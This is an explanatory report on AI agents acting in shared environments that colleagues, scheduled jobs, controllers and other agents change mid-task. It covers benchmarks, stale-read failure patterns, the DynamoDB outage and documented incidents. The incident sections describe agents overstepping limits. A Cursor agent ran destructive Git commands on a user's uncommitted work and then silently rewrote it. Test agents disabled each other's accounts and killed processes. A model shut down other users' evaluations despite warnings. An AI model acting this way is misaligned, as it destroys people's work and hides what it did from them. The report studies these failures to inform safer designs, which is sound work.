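# AI agents in environments that other people and programs are changing

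## Shared environments and the sandboxes that leave other people out

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model receives a task and a text description of the situation, then produces a request to use a tool, such as to read a file, run a command or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model produces its next request. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a step limit. The agent's environment is everything its tools can read or alter, such as a folder of source code, a calendar or a group of servers. The environment's state is its condition at a given moment, including which files exist, what each one contains and which appointments are scheduled.

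People now run AI agents in environments that they also use themselves. Colleagues edit the same files, programs run on timers, and other agents write to the same records. An outside change is one that a person, a program or another agent makes to the environment during the agent's task. It can turn a reasonable step into the wrong one. Yet most of the tests developers use to evaluate agents contain no outside changes.

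### The loop and the sandbox

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, a test of how agents cope when their tools get new versions, write the loop down formally. At step *t* the model maps what it knows so far to an action. The tools execute the action and return an observation, and the observation joins what the model knows at step *t* + 1. For the environment they write a transition function

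T : S × A → S × O

where S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Put in the current state and the agent's action, and out come the next state and what the agent sees. The function has two inputs, and neither is another person. The theory behind the notation does let one treat T as random and hide a colleague's edits in the randomness, but Liu and colleagues have no need to, since nobody else is at work in their environments.

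*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses test environments that change by themselves, and its notation adds triggers to represent these outside changes. Each trigger has a condition, which depends on the state and on time and place, and an effect, e : S → S, which the environment applies as soon as the condition holds. The agent's action is not an input to the effect.

A sandbox is a sealed-off copy of an environment where an agent cannot damage anything real. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. The tester starts each task in a fresh sandbox, lets the agent work, and then usually runs automatic checks on the state the agent left behind. A sandbox is single-occupant if only the agent's actions can change anything in it.

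### Who else changes things

The most familiar source of outside change is a colleague. For example, a developer renames a function in a file that the agent read five minutes ago, and the agent's next edit uses the old name. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents an office-work case in which a booking portal shows the agent the location of a clinic session, and the location changes before the agent confirms the booking.

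Programs make changes too, often with nobody watching. A cron job, which is a command that a computer runs at set times, might delete temporary files every midnight. An agent that started a long data-processing task at eleven could then lose its intermediate results. A CI (continuous integration) pipeline builds and tests software whenever a developer submits new code, and often puts the new version into service as well. If the pipeline deploys someone's unrelated change while an agent is tracing a fault on a live website, new error logs will come from a newer version of the code than the one the agent has been reading.

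A controller is a more unusual case because it reacts to the agent. Operators of large systems often declare the configuration they want in a file, such as three running copies of a web server, and a controller repeatedly compares the real system with the file and corrects any difference. If an agent raises the number to five to handle heavy traffic without changing the file, the controller will soon return it to three. The agent may well conclude that its command failed and issue it again.

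Two agents can also work in one repository (the folder that holds a software project and its recorded history), with one reformatting files while the other edits them. This can happen with only one user, because an agent can delegate tasks to a subagent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of logged coding sessions, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. That percentage does not measure how often the agent and subagent wrote to the same files.

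Whether anyone tells the agent about a change matters a good deal. *ClawMark* (ClawMark Team, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks that run over several simulated working days, separates "loud events" from "silent mutations." The agent gets a message about a loud event, but it can discover a silent mutation only by looking again. In one insurance task, somebody overwrites a table of rates between one day and the next, and the morning message does not mention it.

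### Clutter and attacks are different problems

A cluttered environment is hard to search and easy to misread, but it doesn't change while the agent works. A folder may have nine hundred files, four of them with nearly the same name, but all of them were there at the start. An agent that reads carefully once has what it needs, because reading again would return the same text. The tasks of Liu and colleagues are cluttered in this sense. The agent has on average about 26 tools to choose from, and a task takes between four and five tool calls. Liu and colleagues alter the tools between versions of the test, but not during a run.

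Outside changes also differ from prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file and hopes that the agent will obey them. A teammate who moves a meeting may not even know that an agent exists. The agent should ignore a planted instruction but respect the new meeting time, and an agent that had learned only to distrust unexpected content could restore the old time. Kadu and colleagues separate the two by changing the application's own records without altering the user's request or adding hostile instructions. Outside changes can still be attacks, because an attacker can time a change to fall between an agent's check and its action, and security researchers study that gap for this reason.

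### One deletion, twice

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete the files in the folder `helpers` that nothing uses. The folder holds `dates.py`, `export_csv.py` and `old_login.py`. The agent searches the whole repository for each name and finds the first in eleven places and the other two nowhere. It deletes `export_csv.py` and `old_login.py`, runs the project's tests, which pass, and reports that it has finished.

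This is correct in a sandbox where the agent works alone. No other file used `export_csv.py` when the agent searched, and nobody else was there to add one that did before the agent deleted it. The grader confirms that the two unused files are gone, that `dates.py` remains and that the tests pass.

Suppose the same agent works in a folder it shares with a teammate. The agent runs its search at 10:02. At 10:04 the teammate starts writing a sales report script that loads `export_csv.py`. At 10:06 the agent deletes the file. Its commands, and the information it had when it issued them, are identical to those in the sandbox, but the teammate's script now needs the file and stops with an error. The search result had become a stale read, which means it was correct at 10:02 but out of date by 10:04. The project's tests still pass because nobody has written one for the new script, and the sandbox's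 grader would also give the agent full marks if it were run on the shared folder.

If the repository's history contains `export_csv.py`, the teammate can restore the deleted file in a minute once they have worked out what happened. But if they had been adding a function to it and had not yet committed the change, the deletion may destroy the only copy of that work.

A second search at 10:05 would have found the new script. In the sandbox, a second search can only return what the first one returned, and it uses up a step. So a developer who tunes an agent only on single-occupant sandboxes has no reason to reward looking again, and has a mild reason to discourage it where the number of steps counts.

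### What the common benchmarks contain

The sandbox in the example is typical. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of coding tests such as SWE-bench (repairing real bugs in open-source projects) and Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line). The agent gets a task description and a starting set of files, works towards a solution, and receives a score for the final state. Some newer tests add a simulated user, who can send the agent messages but cannot edit the code.

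Other kinds of agent test follow the same pattern. Hui and colleagues define a static environment as one whose state changes only when the agent calls a tool, and they classify seven well-known tests of tool use as static. They list six more that have no self-contained environment. Together, four papers from 2026 describe eighteen benchmarks as having environments that only the agent changes.

| Who says so | Benchmarks |
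|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench, SWE-Interact, SWE-Together |
| The ClawMark Team | WebArena, OSWorld, Terminal-Bench, MCPMark, Claw-Eval, ClawsBench |
| Hui and colleagues | BFCL-v4, τ-Bench, τ²-Bench, ToolSandBox, ACEBench, ToolAthlon, VitaBench |
| Liu and colleagues | WebArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench |

These lists deserve some suspicion because each comes from a paper that introduces a new benchmark, and the comparison table in such a paper is partly meant to show a gap that the new benchmark fills. At least two entries are doubtful. Hui and colleagues count τ²-Bench as static, while Tan and colleagues cite it as a setting where the simulated user also acts on the shared environment and the agent has to keep track of the results. The ClawMark Team mark ClawsBench as static, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as running on live websites,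 which can change while an agent is using them. The doubtful entries are less central, though. These authors do not dispute that SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld are static, and those three benchmarks have done much to shape how developers compare agents.

The static design is no longer universal. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in environments that change independently of what the agent does, using a platform presented in *ARE* (Froger and colleagues, 2025). Kadu and colleagues also point to OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld in which information changes in the middle of a task.

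Leaving other people out of a sandbox keeps it static, so it is easy to reset for two agents to face the same problem, and failures are easier to explain. Kadu and colleagues observe that when the environment can change, a failure may be the agent's fault, but the planned change may also have misfired, the update may never have reached the agent, or the grader may have scored the run wrongly. Static benchmarks give a clean measurement of an agent working alone, but their scores are misleading when read as forecasts of how the agent will behave among colleagues.

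### How often users and agents change the same repository

Tan and colleagues provide the most direct figure for how common shared environments are in practice. They analysed the SWE-chat data and found that 59.0% of coding sessions contain repository changes attributed to the user. They use this finding to justify a benchmark in which a simulated user edits the code while the agent works.

The sample behind the number is large and unusual. As of September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had gathered almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories. Every developer had installed a logging tool from Entire.io and agreed to publish the logs, which selects for early adopters. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The sample leaves out private company code, where one would expect more people per project, and many sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent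 had done. Tan and colleagues probably used the earlier release of April 2026, which was less than a third of the size. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which drew on SWE-chat logs from January to April, counted 5,785 sessions in 198 repositories.

What the 59.0% measures is a harder question. Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by who wrote the code that ended up in a commit, meaning a set of changes saved to the project's history. In 25.0% of sessions the human wrote all of it, in 33.9% human and agent both contributed, and in 41.1% the agent wrote practically everything. The first two shares add up to 58.9%. The match could be a coincidence, given the different releases, but it suggests that Tan and colleagues counted sessions in which some committed code was the user's. (The 59% in the abstract of the SWE-chat paper is something else, the proportion of agent-written code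 that survives into commits.)

If that reading is right, the figure gives little information about timing, because the logging tool works out authorship at the moment of the commit. It counts a line that the user typed before starting the agent the same as one typed while the agent was running, although only the second is an outside change. In Claude Code the median turn, from the user's prompt to the end of the agent's response, lasts about 20 seconds, and nine in ten finish within a minute and a half. Few people edit much code in 20 seconds, so many of the user's edits during a session probably fall between turns, when the agent is idle but still has the earlier contents of the files in its working text. Baumann and colleagues warn that the transcript may show inconsistent versions of a file when the user and the agent modify it at the same time, but they don't report how often this happens.

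So 59.0% is best read as the share of sessions in which both the user and the agent contributed to the project. It is probably an overestimate of the share in which the user changed something during the agent's task. The analysis does not separately count changes by teammates, scheduled jobs, pipelines or controllers, so the figure can't be used to estimate them. The user's part may also be shrinking, since the share of sessions in which the agent writes nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months of the data.

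## How an agent comes to act on an outdated picture

An agent's context is the text that builds up as it works, including every result its tools have returned. A change made by someone else can make part of this text wrong. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that looks after the code of a small shop. The agent reads a settings file that gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more, and the file's text goes into the context. Somebody then lowers the threshold in the file to 50, but the context still contains 100 because editing the file doesn't update the copy. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no.

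They also define a stale read formally. Let C_j be the context before step j, and let o_i be the text that the agent got when it read some resource R at step i. That text is stale at step j if

o_i ∈ C_j and o_i ≠ read_j(R)

Text in an agent's context is stale when reading the source again would return something different. The agent acts on an outdated picture when it treats stale text as current. Much stale text does no harm because the agent never uses it again.

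### A cache with no invalidation

Liu, Fang and Qian compare the context to a cache, which is a copy of data that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to fetch the original every time. Processors and databases rely on caches, and their designers long ago had to deal with copies that go out of date. One remedy is invalidation, in which a change to the original triggers a signal that marks every copy as unusable, so the next program that wants the data has to fetch it again. Another is to give each copy an expiry time, but an agent's context usually has neither safeguard.

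Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that agent software only adds to the end of the context, so that it can reuse the computation already done on earlier text. An agent that has read a value therefore keeps treating it as current until it reads the value again or the software sends it a notice. The model may also not recognize that the value is getting old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) evaluated 18 models on conversations with tool calls and found that they often ignored how much time had passed between messages when deciding whether to call a tool again. In other cases, they gave too little weight to information they already had.

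Liu, Fang and Qian also measured how often a model recovers unaided. They built 40 question-answering tasks over folders of documents. In each task, they replaced a fact with a false one, waited until the agent had read it, immediately restored the original, and graded the answer against the restored text. Without the swap, all three models they tested answered all 40 questions correctly. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24 right, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 and GLM 5.2 got 15. Even these scores may be too high, because the questions come from HotpotQA, a public collection based on Wikipedia, and a model could sometimes have known the true fact already.

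A notice that the file had changed raised the scores to between 23 and 31. With GLM 5.2, the agent reread a file after the notice in 18 tasks and answered 17 of them correctly. It answered six of the other 22 correctly, although in 14 of those 22 the notice arrived just as the agent was about to answer. The notice seems to have helped mainly by getting the agent to reread files.

### Five failure patterns

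What a stale read destroys depends on who writes what, and in which order. Database researchers named some of these patterns decades ago.

The simplest cause is the check-to-use gap, the time between reading a piece of state and acting on it. Security researchers call the flaw this gap creates TOCTOU (time of check to time of use).

- 14:00: The agent looks at the calendar and finds a meeting room free at four.
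- 14:03: A colleague books the room for four.
- 14:04: The agent emails twelve people and asks them to meet there at four.

A lost update happens when a writer saves a version based on an earlier copy and erases another writer's change. For example, an agent and a teammate might both edit a settings file.

| Time | Agent | Teammate | File afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads the file | | timeout 30, retries 3 |
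| 9:05 | | Saves retries as 5 | timeout 30, retries 5 |
| 9:10 | Saves its own copy with timeout as 60 | | timeout 60, retries 3 |

When the agent saves the whole file to change the timeout line, it unintentionally erases the 5 that the teammate had set on another line, and neither of them sees an error message. A tool that replaced only the timeout line would have kept the teammate's change. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update of this kind in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

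In write skew, two writers change different things. Each change is acceptable by itself, but together they break a rule that covers both. For example, if at least one of two backup servers must stay on, two writers can break that rule by each turning off a different server.

- 9:00: The agent checks and finds both servers running.
- 9:01: A colleague checks and finds the same.
- 9:04: The agent switches off the first server for maintenance.
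- 9:05: The colleague switches off the second.

*A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives the basic form of write skew as r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y], where r1[x] means that the first writer reads x and w2[y] means that the second writes y. Both values end at zero, which breaks the rule. Neither writer overwrote the other's change, so a safeguard that checks only for two writers on the same item doesn't detect the problem. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) lists write skew as possible under snapshot isolation, in which each database user works from a frozen copy of the data, even though it prevents lost updates.

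Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers under one control system. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. One agent had to find and repair every affected service. A second had to prepare a canary (a trial copy that will later take a small share of real traffic) with the same version as a service called geo. The first agent listed the services. At 4.5 seconds the second agent read geo's version, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary with that version. At 8.2 seconds the first agent repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the canary. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still set to the bad version, and nobody would have noticed until it received traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have had the good version.

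The first agent's closing check listed the new canary, but the agent decided that it lay outside the incident. Lyu and colleagues therefore go a little far when they argue that, since every step was right when the agent took it, no stronger model would have acted differently. They also built ten pairs of tasks designed to collide in similar ways, and agents that ran at the same time without coordination got the right result in 13% of trials. Because the pairs were designed to collide, the 13% measures how badly agents do in a collision and can't be used to estimate how common collisions are.

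The fourth pattern is a plan built on a withdrawn premise. Khan constructs an example in which a flight-booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June, and the user moves the trip to 21 June while the agent is drafting the reservation. A longer plan makes matters worse:

- 10:00: The agent reads the date and plans a flight, a hotel and a car.
- 10:05: It books the flight for the 14th.
- 10:07: The user moves the trip to the 21st.
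- 10:10: The agent checks that the hotel has a room on the 14th and books it.
- 10:15: It does the same with the car.

The agent's checks before the last two bookings both passed, but they didn't cover the fact that had changed, which it had read at the start and had no reason to reread. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' memories of their users, stresses that later evidence often makes an earlier belief invalid without contradicting it. For example, a message that a conference has moved online doesn't mention hotels, even though attendees no longer need them. Correcting the old text may not fix the plan either. Liu, Fang and Qian wrote software that replaces or removes stale file contents in the context. All three models got 40 out of 40 with it, but it does not revise summaries and plans that the agent has already based on the old text.

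Last comes a controller that undoes the agent's manual fix, as with the web-server copies described earlier.

- 15:00: A website is slow, and the agent raises the number of web-server copies from three to five.
- 15:01: It counts five copies and reports that it has fixed the problem.
- 15:03: The controller removes two copies.
- 15:20: The website is slow again.

Here the controller makes its change after the agent acts, so a check just before the agent's write finds nothing wrong and a check just after it confirms success. To catch the change, the agent would have to check again after the controller's next pass. A better fix is to change the file the controller reads.

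### The chance of a collision

A simple model shows why the length of the gap matters. Suppose that relevant outside changes arrive at a steady average rate of λ per hour, and that one change makes another neither more nor less likely. Cut the gap Δ into n short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about λΔ/n, so the chance that all of them pass quietly is (1 − λΔ/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λΔ) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one change during the gap is therefore

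p = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

With one relevant change every two hours, λ is 0.5.

| Gap | λΔ | Chance of a relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, for a short script | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 10 minutes, for an agent's task | 0.083 | 8% |
| 4 hours, for a long plan | 2 | 86% |

So a script that ignores other people will nearly always run without trouble, but an agent with a four-hour plan usually won't unless it checks again. When the gap is short, the risk p is close to λΔ, so halving the gap roughly halves the risk. Halving a long gap helps less, and cutting four hours to two only lowers the risk from 86% to 63%.

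The rate also depends on how much the agent has read. If it relies on 50 files and each one changes in a way that matters once every 100 hours, the combined rate is again 0.5 per hour. Lyu and colleagues observe that agents read very broadly, sometimes searching an entire repository, but that most changes to what an agent has read don't affect its plan. Adding a line to a log file, for example, is harmless. λ should count only the changes that matter, so it is hard to estimate from a project's edit history.

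The assumption of independent arrivals often fails too, because people work in bursts. Suppose that a project gets five relevant changes per hour during one hour in ten and none in the rest, for an average of 0.5 per hour. An agent that starts at a random time with a ten-minute gap faces a risk of about 6%, slightly less than the formula gives. But people tend to send agents where others are already working, for example to a service that has just failed and that three engineers are trying to repair. An agent that arrives in the busy hour faces a risk of 57%.

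Scheduled jobs also break the assumption. A job that runs at midnight is certain to fall in a gap from 23:55 to 00:05 and can't fall in one at noon. Two agents triggered by the same alert will collide far more often than their average activity would suggest. A controller acts in response to what the agent did, so its changes also depend on the agent's. Colleagues who know that an agent is working on a file may leave it alone, which lowers the risk of a conflict.

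Measured rates depend on the set-up in the same way. Khan ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o. Agents wrote results based on stale reads in 1% of sessions on one workload, 35% on another and 100% on a third. Khan engineered the two extremes and presents the figures as a test of sensitivity, so they are little help in estimating rates in real use.

### Gaps between tool calls

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers by the security mechanism they address and placed only two in the category for this gap. Both papers are about attackers, but the gap is the same when a colleague makes the change.

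*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes how an agent's information can become outdated between tool calls. The agent reads something with one call and relies on it in a later one, but an attacker or another process may change it in between. To count the tasks with such a gap, Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, and named the remaining 66 tasks TOCTOU-Bench. They checked the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 of the 66, a later call assumed that something read earlier had not changed.

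The 85% figure counts cases where a change could do damage. The labels come from reading the call sequences, so they don't measure how often such a change would occur. Still, the figure suggests that most multi-step office tasks are vulnerable to one.

The remedies that Lilienthal and Hong tried removed few of these gaps. When they had a model rewrite the user's request to encourage safer plans, the number of exposed plans fell only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the exposed sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans. Joining two calls into a single operation did shorten the gap between them. In the Slack environment, the average fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 because the model's reasoning no longer came between the calls. Calls can only be joined this way when the second requires no judgement about what the first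 returned.

The paper reports that the share of executed runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8% when all three remedies were used together. It doesn't explain how the 12% fits with 55 exposed plans out of 66, which is 83%. Perhaps the 12% counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 56 is about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%. In that case, the improvement would be from eight flagged runs to five. The figure for the combined remedies is too uncertain to rely on. GPT-4o was the main model throughout.

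At the rate of 0.5 changes per hour used above, the chance of a change during a 1.70-second gap is about 0.02%. For ordinary outside changes, the seconds between consecutive calls matter much less than the minutes or hours that an agent keeps relying on something it read at the start.

### Gaps within a single click

Web pages are an exception, because they can change every few seconds. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, study agents that operate a browser, and they define the gap within one step. It opens when the agent captures the page and closes when its click or keystroke reaches the page. An error needs the page to change in that time, and it also needs the same action to mean something different afterwards:

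Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The element or value that an action refers to can change between the time an agent checks the page and the time it acts. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads late and covers the spot that the agent is about to click.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents, chosen for popularity and variety of design, on nine pages they built and five real websites. The built pages change on a fixed schedule while the agent is planning. A pop-up covers a link, a ticket price rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600, or a login code expires. The real sites change on their own: eBay and Amazon rotate promotions, Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap update prices, and several people edit a Google Sheets document.

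Seven of the agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, which pick out page elements by identity instead of screen position, passed the five cases in which only the layout moved and failed the remaining nine. An agent can find the right button without noticing that the price beside it has gone up. All ten agents failed on the shared spreadsheet, the case closest to working among colleagues.

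These results show what happens when a change falls inside the gap, and most of the cases were designed to include such a change. Some of the scoring is also strict. On Yahoo Finance, an agent fails if the price has moved by the time it answers, and a person would often fail too because the price updates every few seconds.

The remedy was to check for changes to the page just before each action. While the model plans, standard browser functions record changes to the page's content and layout. If they record none, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels it and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues tested this on one agent, with ten runs of each case, and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. The failure rate fell from 100% to 0%, while a warning about page updates in the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. The check cut the time in which a change could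 go unnoticed from about 10 seconds of planning to 0.13 seconds. Changes deliberately timed to fall within that shorter period did so in only two or three of 1,000 trials.

However, the 0% measures wrong actions prevented, and cancelling an action does not finish the task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, cause needless pauses. If a page changes every five seconds on average and planning takes ten, λΔ is 2, and the check would cancel 86% of actions. The check also covers only changes since the latest view of the page, so it would miss an outdated premise from an hour earlier.

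### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Software that doesn't use a language model can also act on an outdated picture. On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs computing services for other companies, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region. The outage started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the cause.

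Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should stand behind each name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. The failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked, once, that it was newer than the plan in force. It was.
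2. This Enactor then ran unusually slowly and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile the Planner kept producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every name.
4. The first Enactor reached the main DynamoDB name for the region and wrote its old plan over the newer one.
5. The second Enactor had just started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.
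6. The deletion removed every address for that name, and it left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

The worst step came after an automated process applied an outdated plan over a newer one. The overwrite alone would have left the name pointing to an older list of machines, some of which might well have worked, but the clean-up then emptied that list.

Steps 1 to 4 are a check-to-use gap that ends in a lost update. In step 5 the clean-up assumed that plans so old were no longer in use, which had just stopped being true. AWS had made each update a transaction so that two Enactors working at once couldn't leave a name with a mixture of two plans. The transactions kept every record consistent but didn't ensure that it was current. Checking the version at each write, instead of once at the start, would have guarded better against the old plan.

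The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., after the automation failed to repair them. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes, as their cached copies of the empty record expired. Problems in other services that depended on DynamoDB continued into the afternoon and beyond. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

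## Mishaps and collisions in real use

AWS could reconstruct the DynamoDB outage step by step. Incidents with AI agents usually leave less evidence, and the public tends to hear only that an AI deleted something. One useful way to sort these incidents is by whether the harm would have happened if nobody else had changed or owned anything in the environment.

If the harm would have happened without any other person or program involved, the incident is plain overreach, meaning the agent did something its user didn't want in an environment that wasn't changing. Otherwise, the harm depended on somebody else in one of three ways. In a true race, another writer is still making changes when the agent acts, so even information the agent has just checked can be out of date a moment later. In a stale belief, the other party has finished, and the agent acts on old information that checking again would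 have corrected. In mistaken ownership, the agent treats someone else's resource as its own, which can happen even when nothing is changing.

| Class | What the harm depends on | What a test needs to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| True race | Another writer at work at the same moment | Outside changes with precise timing |
| Stale belief | A change that the agent has not taken into account | An outside change at some point in the task |
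| Mistaken ownership | Something that belongs to somebody else | Other people's files or jobs, which can stay still |
| Plain overreach | The agent and its permissions | A single-occupant sandbox |

A race and a stale belief differ in timing, and either can cause a lost update. Real incidents also tend to involve more than one class of mishap.

### The deleted course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In February 2026 he lost the platform's database, and he described that night in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. The loss involved Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform lists the servers and databases it manages in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list.

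1. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev began moving a new website to AWS with Claude Code. He used the Terraform set-up that already ran the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep the projects separate, but sharing saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started to build everything again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed.
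3. He told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
4. During the clean-up he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer, state file included, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
5. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
6. The agent reported that it could not finish with the command-line tool. It would use `terraform destroy` instead, since Terraform had created the resources. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.
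7. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups.

Before step 5, `terraform destroy` would have removed the duplicates and left the course platform alone. After step 5, the same command did much more damage because the restored file accurately listed the live system.

The incident fits best under stale beliefs, though it isn't a clean example. The agent's reason for choosing `destroy` had been sound but no longer was, and checking the state file just before running the command would have shown this. Grigorev supplied the archive in the middle of the task, so its arrival was an announced outside change. But the agent unpacked the archive itself, overwriting the state file it was about to use. A definition that counted only other people's changes would exclude this step, which was the decisive one.

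A set-up mistake on a new laptop explains the duplicates, but the live system was deleted only because the old state file also came back. Fortune (2026) gave the laptop mistake as the root cause, saying it left the automation unable to tell real infrastructure from what was safe to delete. From that summary alone, the case looks like mistaken ownership.

Grigorev blames himself for delegating commands he should have reviewed and for relying on backups he had never fully tested. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he calls the episode embarrassing because he teaches Terraform. The deleted data covered two and a half years of coursework, and one table alone held 1,943,200 rows. AWS still had a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

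### Two writers in one folder

Races are easier to find in code editors, where a person, an agent and the editor itself may all write to the same file. Monperrus, who built a tool for editing files alongside an agent, lists several. In one, the agent built into the Antigravity editor writes a new file piece by piece while the editor autosaves open files on a timer. If the timer goes off first, the editor saves an empty file. The agent then finds that the file already exists and skips the rest of its text, which is lost. Monperrus also cites a report that Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, applied edits that later messages in the conversation had superseded, which is closer to a stale belief than to a race.

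A fuller account comes from the user forum of Cursor, another editor with an agent. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree*, Prejsnar (2026) describes a long reorganisation of a Java program. The folder already held a lot of work that Prejsnar had not committed, so Git, which records a project's history, had no copy of it. The agent was told to continue until every item on the plan was complete. It started several subagents that could all write to the folder and gave them overlapping sets of files. The subagents then overwrote one another's edits.

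The recovery was worse. According to Prejsnar, the agent used Git commands that discard changes, including `git reset --hard`, which returns files to the last commit, and `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track. Earlier uncommitted work disappeared, along with a set of project rules that had never been committed. The agent then started to rewrite the missing work without telling anyone that it was gone.

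This report contains two kinds of harm. The subagents' overwriting was a true race. The larger loss came from mistaken ownership, when the agent discarded the user's unfinished work as if it were part of its own failed attempt. The race still contributed to that loss, because it created the problem the agent was trying to recover from.

Cursor's staff accepted the blame. They explained that the subagents shared a folder with nothing to coordinate who wrote where, and that a setting called Auto-Run let the agent issue destructive commands without asking. They said they had seen the problem before. But Prejsnar posted no logs, and the staff's diagnosis seems to be based on Prejsnar's description, so the exact order of the commands is uncertain.

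Agents can also make a collision worse by fighting back. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Every model tested soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled the other agents' accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed their processes.

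How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. The contradictory orders made conflict certain, so these figures don't show how common collisions are. Anthropic says something it saw in real deployment inspired the test, but it doesn't describe the event, so the event can't count as a documented incident.

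### Other people's jobs

The clearest case of mistaken ownership appears in Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks. One evaluation on a server had stopped producing useful results, and a researcher asked an early version of the model to end it. The model did so in a way that took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

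The other evaluations were running before the request and would have kept running after it, so the mishap did not depend on timing. The command would have done much less harm if the researcher had been the only person with jobs on the server. Checking the list of jobs again would have helped only if the list showed whose they were.

"Mistaken" may be too generous. Anthropic classifies the event as recklessness, a term it says it uses loosely, without generally implying anything about the model's internal reasoning. The model may have thought the other evaluations were the researcher's, or it may equally have picked a broad command without regard to whose jobs it would affect. The answer to the causal question is the same in both cases, which is an advantage of sorting by who owned what.

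A smaller example appears in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature in which a second model reviews risky commands before they run. A user told the agent "cancel my job." The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. Anthropic adapted the example from an internal incident log, describes only an attempt and mentions no damage. In another example, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only local ones.

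Anthropic sorts such cases differently. It calls a case an "honest mistake" when the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. It calls an agent "overeager" when it understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. This division is sensible for improving the model, but it requires knowing what the agent took to be true, and logs are a better record of who owned a job and who changed a file.

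### PocketOS and a database nobody else had touched

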